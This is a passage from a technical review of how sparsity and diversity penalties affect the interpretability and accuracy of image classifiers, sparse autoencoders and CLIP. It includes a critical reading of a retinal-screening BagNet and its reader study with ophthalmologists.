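The last column is the share of the evidence for the predicted class that falls within the bird's outline, which the researchers widened slightly to allow for the coarse patches. The dense version already had the diversity loss and its detectors responded in different places, but about two-thirds of the evidence came from the background. Detectors can be diverse even when one responds to leaves and another to branches, so diversity can't explain the improvement in the final model.

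The l1 penalty on positions explains at least some of the improvement. Increasing its strength raised both accuracy and the share of evidence on the bird. In pictures of one finch, responses are scattered in the background without the penalty and concentrated on parts of the bird with it. How the detectors are selected also matters. Two versions used a very similar training procedure but older selection methods. One reached 84.6% accuracy with 78.0% of the evidence on the bird, and the other reached 85.4% with 86.0%.

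Increasing the weight of the diversity loss raised SID@5, so the two penalties seem to have different effects here. The diversity loss spreads the detectors over different parts of the image, and the l1 penalty removes responses from places that don't help the classification. The final network was just as accurate with only 40 detectors and four per class.

### Penalties on cosine similarity

*Take 5* includes one test of a penalty closer to pairwise cosine similarity, the Feature Redundancy Loss that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2020. It penalises the cosine similarity between the outputs of the most-used detectors, compared over the positions in a picture. On birds, aircraft and cars, the final accuracies with the penalty were 82.6%, 88.2% and 90.9%, against 83.4%, 88.1% and 91.1% with no diversity penalty. Diversity@5 didn't improve on any of the three datasets.

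This is only weak evidence against cosine penalties. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy, which may have been too low to change the detectors much. They also applied the penalty to only ten detectors at a time, and diversity@5 is more similar to their own loss than to a cosine. Still, the test shows that such a penalty doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit.

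QPM uses cosine similarity differently, to select detectors. It computes the correlation between each detector's activation and each class, then tries to avoid choosing two detectors with similar lists of correlations. The researchers tested this similarity term by removing it. To measure redundancy, they found the highest cosine similarity between each detector's activations and any other detector's, then averaged these values over the final classifier's 50 detectors.

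| Selection on CUB-2011 | Accuracy | SID@5 | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the classes only | 84.6% | 89.0% | 0.339 |
| With a preference for localised detectors | 84.4% | 90.3% | 0.335 |
| With the similarity term | 85.0% | 88.5% | 0.227 |
| With both | 85.1% | 89.6% | 0.246 |

The similarity term lowered the cosine by about a third, and the reduction persisted through the further training. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, about as much as it varied between runs. SID@5 didn't rise, so making detectors fire on different pictures doesn't necessarily make them respond in different places. The test also suggests that choosing dissimilar detectors can reduce redundancy without a cosine penalty during training. It doesn't show whether people found the less similar detectors easier to understand.

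The cleanest test of a cosine penalty comes from sparse autoencoders rather than classifiers. Korznikov and colleagues added one to an autoencoder that otherwise used the same kind of TopK rule, with the same data in the same order. With $m$ units and outgoing weight vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, their penalty is essentially

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2 .$$

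The penalty compares each unit only with its most similar neighbour, so it is highly sensitive to duplicates, as the SemanticLens redundancy score is. Comparing all 65,536 units with one another would be slow, so at each training step the researchers divided them at random into eight groups and compared units only within a group. Two duplicates land in the same group in about one step in eight, which is often enough over a long training run. The average similarity to the nearest neighbour was about 0.10 with four groups and 0.20 with 64, still well below the level without the penalty.

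Earlier sections gave their main results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They repeated the experiment on a later layer of that model and on Llama 3 8B, again with an average of 70 active units:

| Autoencoder | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Composition | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TopK over a batch | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.843 |
| Gemma, with cosine penalty | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.836 |
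| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.811 |
| Llama, TopK over a batch | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.769 |
| Llama, with cosine penalty | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.762 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.722 |

The penalty more than halved absorption in both models and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Because sparsity stayed the same, the improvement can be attributed to diversity. The drop in absorption is more convincing than the drop in cosine similarity, which the penalty targets directly, or the drop in composition score. Composition measures how well a second autoencoder can rebuild the weight vectors from a few shared parts, and vectors nearly at right angles are harder to rebuild this way whatever they represent.

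Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of units, so that the smaller groups have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. They had much less absorption than autoencoders with a cosine penalty, even though their units were slightly more similar to one another, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jin and colleagues got further improvements by supplementing the cosine penalty with one of their own, which combines outgoing weights with activations.

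With the cosine penalty, about 9% of units also had no counterpart in the ordinary TopK autoencoder, meaning that their cosine similarity with every unit there was below 0.2. In the reverse comparison, 1.5% of the ordinary autoencoder's units had no counterpart. The unmatched units from the penalised autoencoder may represent patterns that the ordinary one missed, but a unit with random weights would probably pass the same test. A more persuasive example is an ordinary unit that fires only on the word "Queen". Its outgoing weights are close to the sum of those of two penalised units, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general, so the ordinary unit had absorbed part of the broader concept.

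### Whether people recognise the patterns

The evidence about what the image detectors mean comes mostly from the researchers' own inspection. In *Take 5*, they compared each detector's average activation on birds with and without a labelled attribute. Some detectors corresponded to colours and one to needle-shaped beaks, while others matched no attribute clearly. They also identified a detector for aircraft with four engines. As a check, they looked at the pictures of two four-engined aircraft that activated it least, and the engines weren't clearly visible. They note that the detector might also respond to propellers.

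A convincing explanation for one class can be misleading for others. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a QPM detector for the red eye that distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird. Between these two species, the detector's activation was higher on red-eyed birds by almost four times its average activation. Across all 200 species, most of this difference disappeared because the detector also responded to other patterns in less similar birds. They suggest that QPM's detectors may respond to one pattern among similar classes but to several patterns overall. This is an anecdote about one detector, but it shows that a diversity loss and a compact readout don't eliminate polysemantic detectors.

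It is still unknown whether a pairwise cosine penalty on a classifier's activations helps people understand its decisions, because none of these experiments isolates that penalty and tests the result with human judges. Ranjbar and colleagues removed a correlation penalty from their emotion classifier but didn't test the result with people. Korznikov and colleagues penalised weights rather than activations and used a language model as the judge.

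## A penalised classifier tested with eye doctors

Eye doctors have worked with one penalised classifier, the sparse BagNet, in an experiment that measured their decisions. The classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's small blood vessels and the leading cause of blindness in people of working age. The early signs are very small lesions, such as microaneurysms (bulges in the vessels) and haemorrhages. Doctors grade the disease as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative). Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) introduced the classifier in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* so that a doctor could check each of its decisions by looking at the few places in the retinal photograph that produced it.

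### From patches to a score

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 filters. Each output of its last convolutional layer therefore depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels. The photographs are 512 pixels wide and neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, which gives about 60 × 60, or 3,600, overlapping patches.

Let $m_j(p)$ be the output of detector $j$ at patch $p$, and $P$ the number of patches. Averaging over the picture and applying the readout weights are both sums, so Djoumessi and colleagues could swap the two steps without changing any score:

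$$s_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p m_j(p)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p e_k(p),\qquad e_k(p)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,m_j(p).$$

The number $e_k(p)$ is the evidence for class $k$ in patch $p$. These numbers form an evidence map, and the class score is the map's average. The map is therefore a step in the network's calculation, whereas heatmaps computed after training only approximate how a network reached its decision.

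The training loss is the cross-entropy plus an l1 penalty on the maps,

$$\lambda\sum_k\sum_p |e_k(p)|.$$

This penalty applies to weighted sums of detector outputs, not to the outputs themselves. Rescaling the outputs and the readout weights leaves $e_k(p)$ unchanged and so can't lower the penalty. However, the evidence in a patch can be zero even when many detectors fire there, if their contributions cancel. A sparse map therefore shows where the evidence is, but not which of the 2,048 detectors produced it. The doctor has to recognise the pattern by looking at the patch.

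On a single picture, the penalty discourages evidence that cancels out but doesn't favour concentrated evidence. With four patches, the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a score of 1 and a sum of absolute values of 4, while (5, −3, 4, −2) gives the same score with a sum of 14. Evidence becomes concentrated through training on many pictures. Ordinary background looks much the same in healthy and diseased eyes, so treating it as evidence of disease helps on some pictures and hurts on others. Lesions occur mostly in diseased eyes, so evidence from them helps more consistently and is more likely to remain despite the penalty.

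For the main task, λ was 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even this small weight matters because the penalty adds up thousands of values, while each patch contributes only 1/3,600 of its evidence to the score. If training could adjust each map freely, extra evidence would stop reducing the training loss once the correct class had a probability of about 0.82. The penalty may therefore make the classifier less confident as well as its maps sparser.

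### Fewer highlights, more of them on lesions

Djoumessi and colleagues trained and tested the networks on a public collection of 45,923 retinal photographs, keeping 15% for testing. The task was to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, which require a referral. They compared the sparse BagNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with the same BagNet without the penalty.

| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Highlighted patches that contain a lesion |
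|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.942 | 0.810 | – |
| Dense BagNet | 0.936 | 0.779 | 0.219 |
| Sparse BagNet | 0.928 | 0.750 | 0.791 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and sensitivity by 2.9, so the sparse network missed about three more of every hundred diseased eyes. (The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity fit together only if about 27% of the test pictures counted as diseased. That is the share of grades 1 to 4, while grades 2 to 4 make up 12%, so the task may really have been to detect any retinopathy.)

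The last column comes from 15 photographs on which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions. A patch counts as highlighted if it has positive evidence for disease. With the penalty, nearly four in five highlighted patches contained a lesion, compared with about one in five without it. When the researchers showed the ophthalmologist the few apparent mistakes again, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. That is encouraging, but she knew the network had highlighted those patches, and she didn't re-examine a matching set that it hadn't highlighted.

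The sparse maps also agreed better with the diagnosis. In healthy eyes, the share of non-zero evidence that pointed towards "healthy" rose from 92% to 99%. In diseased eyes, the share that pointed towards disease rose from 15% to 37%. Most of the evidence in diseased eyes still pointed towards "healthy", probably because most of the retina has no lesions.

Part of the large gain in precision may come from how the researchers counted patches. A dense map can contain many patches with slightly positive evidence, and each counts as much as the strongest. In *Soft-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2025) applied the same penalty to evidence maps in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and scored only the 15 strongest patches in each picture. On 65 annotated retinal photographs, the share of these patches that overlapped a lesion rose from 40% to 52% in the ResNet and from 54% to 65% in the VGG. These networks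 base each patch's evidence on a much larger area than a BagNet does, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the strongest patches improve less than the 2023 figures imply.

Djoumessi and Berens also hid the strongest patches one after another and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. Confidence should fall faster if the penalty concentrates the decision in those patches. On the retinal photographs, adding the penalty barely changed the average remaining confidence in the ResNet (from 0.79 to 0.78) and raised it in the VGG (from 0.73 to 0.78). On cross-sectional scans of the retina, it lowered the ResNet's average from 0.84 to 0.57. Better agreement with a doctor's annotations therefore doesn't guarantee that the highlighted patches have more influence on the network's decision.

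The l1 penalty suits small lesions better than large ones. On chest X-rays, where pneumonia can cover a large area, it kept the largest share of the evidence inside the region doctors had marked, but a squared penalty covered more of that region. Coverage may matter more to a doctor who wants to see how far the disease extends.

### The grade that the sparse network never recognised

Djoumessi and colleagues also trained both BagNets to predict all five grades. They used a λ of 6 × 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of the value for two classes. Accuracy fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the results for individual grades look much worse.

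| True grade | Share of all pictures | Correct, dense BagNet | Correct, sparse BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 73% | 97% | 98% |
| 1, mild | 15% | 34% | 29% |
| 2, moderate | 8% | 68% | 70% |
| 3, severe | 3% | 52% | 0% |
| 4, proliferative | 1% | 43% | 22% |

The sparse network classified 95% of severe cases as moderate and the remaining 5% almost entirely as healthy. It also classified 70% of proliferative cases as moderate. Severe cases make up only 3% of the pictures, so misclassifying another 52% of them lowers overall accuracy by just 1.6 points or so, roughly the whole drop the researchers observed. The problem was clearer in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and fell from 0.830 to 0.780. It didn't show up at all in the two-class test, where moderate and severe cases both count as diseased.

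The researchers attributed this to the sparse BagNet not being designed to detect the larger lesions that occur in severe and proliferative disease. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dense BagNet uses the same small patches and still recognised half of the severe cases.

Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) offer a different reason in a later paper, *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*. They again found that stronger sparsity often made networks miss late stages, and attributed this to the small number of such cases in the training data. The dense BagNet had the same shortage, so rarity can't explain the failure without the penalty either. The two explanations may work together, though nobody has tested this directly. If severe and moderate eyes contain similar lesions, treating a patch with those lesions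 as evidence for "severe" helps on severe pictures but hurts on moderate ones, which are nearly three times as common. The average benefit would then be small enough for even a weak penalty to remove it.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers added an attention module, which combines information from distant patches before the network computes the evidence map. They report that this reduced the problem with late stages. With a BagNet below the attention module, the penalty lowered kappa from 0.838 to 0.809, a smaller drop than in 2023. With a ResNet-50 instead, it lowered kappa from 0.830 to 0.800. The ResNet's outputs depend on areas 427 pixels wide, large enough to contain big lesions, yet the penalty reduced kappa about as much as with the BagNet. This is modest evidence that lesion size isn't the main cause of the drop.

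### Six ophthalmologists, with and without the highlights

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sparse BagNet helps doctors. They trained it to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases, which even experienced ophthalmologists find hard to detect. Its accuracy was 0.906, compared with 0.914 for a ResNet-50. On 65 photographs that three ophthalmologists had annotated, 96% of the regions it highlighted contained a lesion. The figure was 97% for moderate cases but 78% for mild ones.

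Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience then judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. Three of them were authors of the paper and had also annotated the 65 photographs. They worked under three conditions:

- without AI;
- with the network's prediction and its confidence;
- with the prediction, the confidence and up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence for disease.

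Each condition used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild cases and moderate cases. The researchers chose them so that the network classified 15 of every 20 correctly, which fixed its accuracy at 75%. Each condition produced 360 decisions, 120 for each grade.

| Result | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
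| Accuracy, mild cases | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate cases | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

(The paper's text doesn't give the accuracies for moderate cases, but they follow from the other figures.)

The prediction alone raised overall accuracy by 14.7 points (p = 0.0001), and adding the boxes raised it by another 2.8. For healthy eyes, both kinds of assistance were significantly better than none, and the small difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.86). Neither had a significant effect for moderate cases.

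The paper's case that the boxes improve accuracy rests on the mild cases. The ophthalmologists did significantly better on these with the boxes than without AI (p = 0.0003), while the improvement from the prediction alone wasn't significant (p = 0.10). Showing that the boxes made the difference requires comparing the two AI conditions with each other. The ophthalmologists got 74 of 120 decisions right with the prediction alone and 88 when they also saw the boxes, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.13). With so few decisions, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points would usually not be significant, and the researchers hadn't calculated beforehand how many decisions they needed. The boxes may well help with mild cases, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

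The effect on speed is much clearer. Adding the boxes to the prediction cut the average time by about a quarter (p < 0.0001). The drop was significant for healthy eyes (16.3 to 11.2 seconds) and mild cases (17.5 to 12.1), but not for moderate cases (11.7 to 10.1, p = 0.17). Doctors were also faster with the boxes than with no AI at every grade. For mild cases, the paper reports p = 0.180 for that comparison but calls it significant. The confidence intervals barely overlap (13.5 to 17.0 seconds against 10.8 to 13.6), so 0.180 is probably a misprint for 0.018.

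The ophthalmologists' average confidence rating was slightly lower with the boxes than without AI, though not significantly (p = 0.054). A study that measured only confidence would therefore have missed the benefit seen in their decision times.

When the network was wrong, neither kind of assistance significantly affected the doctors' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network's errors did no harm. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 15 such photographs per condition, the study could have missed moderate harm.

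The p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The statistical model included the condition and the grade but not the individual ophthalmologist or photograph, so it treated 360 decisions by six people on 60 photographs as independent. The paper also doesn't describe randomising the order of the conditions. If everyone did the condition with boxes last, practice could explain some of the time saved, although times didn't fall between the first two conditions.

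An earlier experiment by Sayres and colleagues used heatmaps computed after the classifier was trained. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, doctors graded more accurately with a prediction and a heatmap than with a prediction alone, but the heatmap slowed them down at first. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* notes that the heatmaps also led graders to diagnose disease in healthy eyes, though less often as they gained experience. The sparse BagNet study found no such harm in healthy eyes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the sparse maps.

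The reader study also didn't include severe or proliferative cases, and the ophthalmologists only had to choose between "retinopathy" and "no retinopathy". It therefore couldn't show whether the highlights mislead doctors when they grade severity, which is the task the five-grade sparse network had failed.

Most importantly for judging the penalty, the experiment compared boxes with no boxes and had no condition that used a dense map. A BagNet trained without the penalty also produces an evidence map, and the researchers could have drawn boxes around its 12 strongest patches. Those boxes would probably have contained fewer lesions, but they might still have saved time by giving the ophthalmologists somewhere to start. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* reports a user study for another eye disease, in which the sparse BagNet's explanations agreed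 well with ophthalmologists' expertise, but that agreement doesn't measure the penalty's contribution either. Measuring it would require doctors to judge the same kinds of photographs with equally many boxes from a dense and a sparse network of similar accuracy.

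## When the penalties cost accuracy

Training a classifier at one penalty strength λ gives only one accuracy and one average number of active detectors, which is too little to show how the penalty affects accuracy. Researchers therefore train the classifier many times while raising λ, and plot accuracy against the number of active detectors or against a measure such as clarity. The plot shows the range of λ over which explanations get shorter or clearer without a loss of accuracy.

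### Reading a trade-off curve

Suppose one method gives 90% accuracy with 40 active detectors, and another gives 88% with 10. Neither is better on both counts. The first method might reach 89% with 10 detectors at a higher λ, which would make it the better choice for short explanations, but we couldn't tell from these two results. Comparing the methods at the same λ wouldn't help, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and on the rest of the loss.

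Reporting only the best λ can also make a useless penalty look helpful. Suppose that ten values of λ are tried once each and make no difference to accuracy, which varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about as much as in the bird classifiers of Norrenbrock and colleagues. The best of the ten runs will then, on average, beat the mean by about 0.46 points. Researchers can guard against this by repeating each setting with several random seeds and choosing λ on different data from the final test.

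The baseline should match the sparse network in width or loss, as the dense models in *Sparse Transformer* did. Accuracy should also be reported for each class, since the sparse BagNet lost little overall accuracy but missed every severe case.

### A sweep with known patterns

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, varied the strength of an l1 penalty in a classifier whose detectors have a known physical meaning. Each input is a snapshot of a grid of atoms, each recorded as +1 or −1. The grid's behaviour changes during the experiment, and the classifier predicts whether a snapshot comes from before or after the change. The data come from two experiments, named Ising and XY after the models of magnetism they imitate.

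Each detector examines a small pattern of sites, from a single atom to a 2 × 2 block, at every position in the grid, and averages the results. Because the inputs are only +1 or −1, any such average equals a weighted sum of simpler averages. For a pair of neighbours, it is

$$c_0+c_1\,\overline{S_i}+c_2\,\overline{S_iS_{i+1}},$$

where $S_i$ is the value of atom $i$ and the bars mark averages over the grid. The researchers can therefore find out what a detector measures by fitting the constants.

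The penalty is $\sum_k\lambda_k|z_k|$, where $z_k$ is the output of detector $k$ and can be negative here. Larger patterns get a larger λ. In the main experiments, λ was 0.001 for one-site patterns, 0.1 for two-site patterns, 10 for three-site patterns and 1,000 for four-site patterns. For the sweep, Cybiński and colleagues varied the highest λ, which also changes the intermediate values, and trained ten networks at each setting.

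Once the highest λ exceeded about 0.1, the same detectors remained at every setting, one for the Ising data and three for the XY data. Accuracy hardly changed across the sweep. At the main setting, it was 99.1% for Ising and 93.5% for XY.

The flat curve shows that accuracy did not depend on the larger patterns, but it does not show that an l1 penalty of any strength would leave accuracy unchanged. The sweep kept λ at 0.001 for single sites, so it never penalized every detector heavily. Several layers with very weak weight decay also follow the detectors, so training could avoid part of the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging later weights.

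Accuracy fell when larger patterns were available to the network and the penalty then removed them. On the XY data, suppressing a 4 × 4 pattern lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Requiring each detector to respond the same way to all rotations of its pattern also lowered accuracy by about a point, but it reduced the number of surviving detectors from five to three.

Whether the right detectors survived depends on what they are supposed to find. The Ising detector measures magnetisation, the average value of all the atoms. This suits the labels, because the automatic methods that produced them picked out an early change, when the atoms leave their uniform starting state. But the detector doesn't identify the later phase transition, in which neighbouring atoms start to alternate.

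On the XY data, physicists identify the transition using a quantity closely related to the squared magnetisation in one direction, X. The classifier uses this squared magnetisation too, but relies mostly on products of measurements in another direction, Z, taken on neighbouring and diagonal atoms. A formula with only those two products matches 96.5% of its decisions. In a test with equal numbers of snapshots, accuracy was 70.3% with X measurements alone and 91.2% with Z measurements alone. So the penalty kept the patterns that best separated the labels, which aren't necessarily the ones a physicist would consider fundamental.

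### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, made a much larger model sparse during training without an l1 penalty. CLIP learns to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and can then classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. The researchers added a ReLU to the final layer and made that layer 72 times as wide, with 55,296 units. They also capped the number by which CLIP multiplies its similarity scores, because a lower cap produced sparser activations. Two of their models differ only in this cap:

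| Model | Active units | Six general tests | ImageNet | Finding the right picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 45.5% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 43.7% |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 41.8% |

Sparsity didn't reduce average classification accuracy, but it did make retrieval worse, and the loss grew as sparsity increased. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several subjects.

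They also compared their models with two sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on finished CLIP models. On ImageNet pictures, the sparse model scored 0.549 for clarity and the sparser one scored 0.559. The autoencoders scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset baseline was 0.485. The two sparse models used 469 and 344 units per picture, while one autoencoder used 916 and the other more than 10,000. Replacing CLIP's vectors with the first autoencoder's reconstructions lowered accuracy on the general tests from 57.5% to 56.6%.

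The comparison supports building sparsity in from the start, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from doing so, because that autoencoder belongs to a smaller CLIP model and was trained only on ImageNet.

The wider layer adds 14% to the parameters of the image network, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains the gains in accuracy. In their small-scale experiments, widening the layer without the ReLU didn't improve accuracy, and adding the ReLU without widening the layer reduced it, so the gains seem to require both.

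An l1 penalty and TopK with K = 512 did worse than the ReLU in these small experiments. Both cut the number of active units sharply from the start of training, while sparsity developed gradually with the ReLU. This is consistent with the argument for raising λ slowly, although the experiments did not include a gradual l1 schedule.

### Accuracy gains from opposite penalties

Some penalties on activations improve accuracy, but the gains don't all point towards sparse, diverse detectors. *WLD-Reg*, the 2023 method whose rescaling problem came up earlier, measures the similarity of detectors $n$ and $m$ over $N$ inputs as

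$$s_{nm}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,(a_n(x_i)-a_m(x_i))^2\big),$$

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls as the activations differ. (Another version of *WLD-Reg* leaves the difference unsquared.) One variant penalises the sum of these similarities. Another puts them in a table and rewards a large determinant, which is 1 when all detectors are completely dissimilar and 0 when two are identical. Both variants add a squared penalty on activations to prevent rescaling.

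The table gives error rates on ImageNet, including those for the penalty on the cosine of incoming weights that Ayinde and colleagues proposed.

| Network | No diversity penalty | Cosine of weights | WLD-Reg, sum | WLD-Reg, determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.84% | 23.95% | 23.24% | 23.34% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 22.42% | 22.41% | 21.95% | 21.75% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.70% | 22.67% | 22.25% | 22.44% |
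| ResNet-101 | 22.33% | 22.36% | 22.14% | 21.87% |

The gains were small but appeared in all four networks, whereas the penalty on weights made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a third variant lowered ResNet-50's average error over three seeds from 33.4% to 32.0%.

The method seems to work by reducing overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training data. With the sum variant, the gap between training and test error for ResNet-50 on ImageNet shrank from 2.87 to 1.15 points. Test error fell by only 0.60 points, so training error must have risen by about 1.1. The benefit was also larger on CIFAR-100 when a fifth of the training labels were wrong, with error falling from 45.1% to 40.0%.

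These results are weak evidence about combining a cosine penalty with l1, because WLD-Reg counts two detectors as identical on any input where both are silent. If two detectors each fire on a different 1% of inputs, their cosine is 0, but their WLD-Reg similarity is at least 0.98 because both are silent on the other 98%. WLD-Reg therefore discourages sparse firing.

An older method has a name that suggests a sparsity penalty but does the reverse. Targeted sparsity regularisation, from Huesmann, Klemm and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting the Full Capacity of Deep Neural Networks while Avoiding Overfitting*, rewards a layer for spreading its activity over many filters. At each position, a softmax turns the filters' outputs into shares $p_l$, and training maximises their entropy,

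$$H=-\sum_l p_l\ln p_l ,$$

which is highest when all filters respond equally. The method can also penalise correlations between filter weights, since identical filters would maximise the entropy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for networks of three widths, trained with plain gradient descent, and for the widest one trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

| Training | Narrowest | Medium | Widest | Widest, Adam |
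|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 34.9% | 36.0% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Batch normalisation | 36.3% | 43.0% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| Entropy reward, all layers but the last | 26.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% | 39.6% |
| Entropy reward in later layers, decorrelated first layer | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.2% | 40.8% |

Discouraging sparsity raised accuracy by almost 18 points in the widest network, but only by about two with Adam. This large difference between optimisers suggests that much of the gain came from fixing a poor training setup.

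A follow-up, *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), found that sparsity rose shortly before the test loss began to rise. A version of the entropy reward gave 51.2% accuracy, compared with 38.5% with no regularisation and 32.7% with an l1 penalty on weights. The rewarded network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for 30, so the comparison is uneven, although the unregularised network had begun to overfit after about four epochs.

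Rising sparsity may accompany overfitting without causing it. The entropy also depends on scale. Outputs of 2 and 0 give an entropy of 0.37, while outputs of 0.2 and 0 give 0.69, almost the maximum for two filters. The reward could therefore limit overfitting by shrinking the outputs, without making more filters useful. Still, these experiments are good evidence that sparse activations don't by themselves prevent overfitting.

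### Where a penalty is likely to be free

Accuracy is most clearly helped by **spare width**, which means having many more detectors to choose from than the network uses on any one input. The sparse CLIP models kept their classification accuracy with under 1% of units active because they had 55,296 to choose from. The TopK language models needed eight times as many detectors as a dense model to match its loss.

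When a classifier is **overfitting**, almost any penalty may improve its accuracy. One sign that a penalty has reduced overfitting is that training error rises while test error falls, as with WLD-Reg. Reduced overfitting might also explain Elite BackProp's higher accuracy on road photographs. Such improvements are weak evidence that sparsity or diversity itself helped, since Huesmann and colleagues got one by rewarding dense activity.

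An l1 penalty also suits tasks where the evidence is **small and local**, because a few strong responses can be enough to determine the classification. In the atom grids, patterns no larger than 2 × 2 contained nearly all the useful information. Retinal lesions and the distinguishing parts of birds are also small and local.

### Where a penalty is likely to cost accuracy

An l1 penalty can remove evidence spread across many weak detectors because it shrinks each activation separately. Suppose twenty patterns each have an ideal activation of 0.1, another has an ideal activation of 1, and all have equal readout weights. Together, the twenty contribute twice as much as the single pattern. With λ = 0.2, soft thresholding sets all twenty to zero but reduces the single pattern only to 0.8. The falling retrieval scores of the sparse CLIP models are consistent with this, since a caption may depend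 on several minor objects.

**Rare classes** suffer mainly when they share detectors with common ones. Suppose a detector fires on a share $f$ of inputs but helps only with a class that makes up a share $q$. If its average marginal help on that class is $g$, the benefit outweighs the penalty only if

$$q\,g>\lambda f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g>\lambda\,\frac{f}{q}.$$

A detector that fires only on the rare class has $f=q$, so rarity makes no difference. If it also fires on a common class, it has to help more. In the retinal data, severe cases make up 3% of pictures and moderate ones 8%, so a detector that fires on both but helps only with severe cases needs to be 3.7 times as helpful as one that fires only on severe cases. This may partly explain why the sparse BagNet failed on severe cases.

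**Narrow layers** have little spare capacity for an additional objective. Adding a ReLU to CLIP without widening the layer lowered accuracy, and Huesmann and colleagues' narrowest network lost eight points when the entropy reward was applied to nearly every layer. QPM lost only 1.5 points on birds with just 50 detectors, perhaps because its detectors can adapt after selection.

**Concepts that occur together** can lead to errors that may not show up in training accuracy. With the earlier split detectors, one for left-facing beaks and one for the wings of right-facing birds, the readout can still classify every training picture. But neither detector fires on a new picture of a right-facing bird whose wing is hidden, even though its beak is visible. The sweeps described above don't isolate this case, so how much it lowers accuracy is unknown.

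Redundancy can make a classifier more robust, as in Doimo and colleagues' networks, so removing duplicate detectors may reduce accuracy on unusual pictures. The sparse CLIP results are mixed. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, but fell from 71.5% to 70.2% on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set modelled on ImageNet.

### Relying on a single concept

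Sparse readout weights can remove useful redundancy even when the detectors don't change. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, extracted concepts from trained image networks and fitted a sparse readout to them. They found that sparse weights made the classifier rely too heavily on one concept.

An l1 penalty on readout weights can reduce accuracy by making a class score depend on one concept when two would be useful. Suppose two concepts always occur together, with activations of 1 and 0.8. To add 1 to the class score, the readout needs a weight of 1 on the stronger concept or 1.25 on the weaker one, so the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the stronger concept. If something hides that concept in a new picture, the score loses the full 1, even if the other concept is plainly visible.

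To remedy this, the researchers used concept dropout, which randomly sets each concept to zero during training. At their rate of 0.2, a readout that relies on one concept loses its evidence 20% of the time, while one that can use either of two concepts loses both only 4% of the time. Training therefore encourages the readout to spread the decision over more concepts. Accuracy on ImageNet was highest at a moderate dropout rate, and more dropout made the explanations less sparse, so dropout partly undoes the weight penalty's effect.

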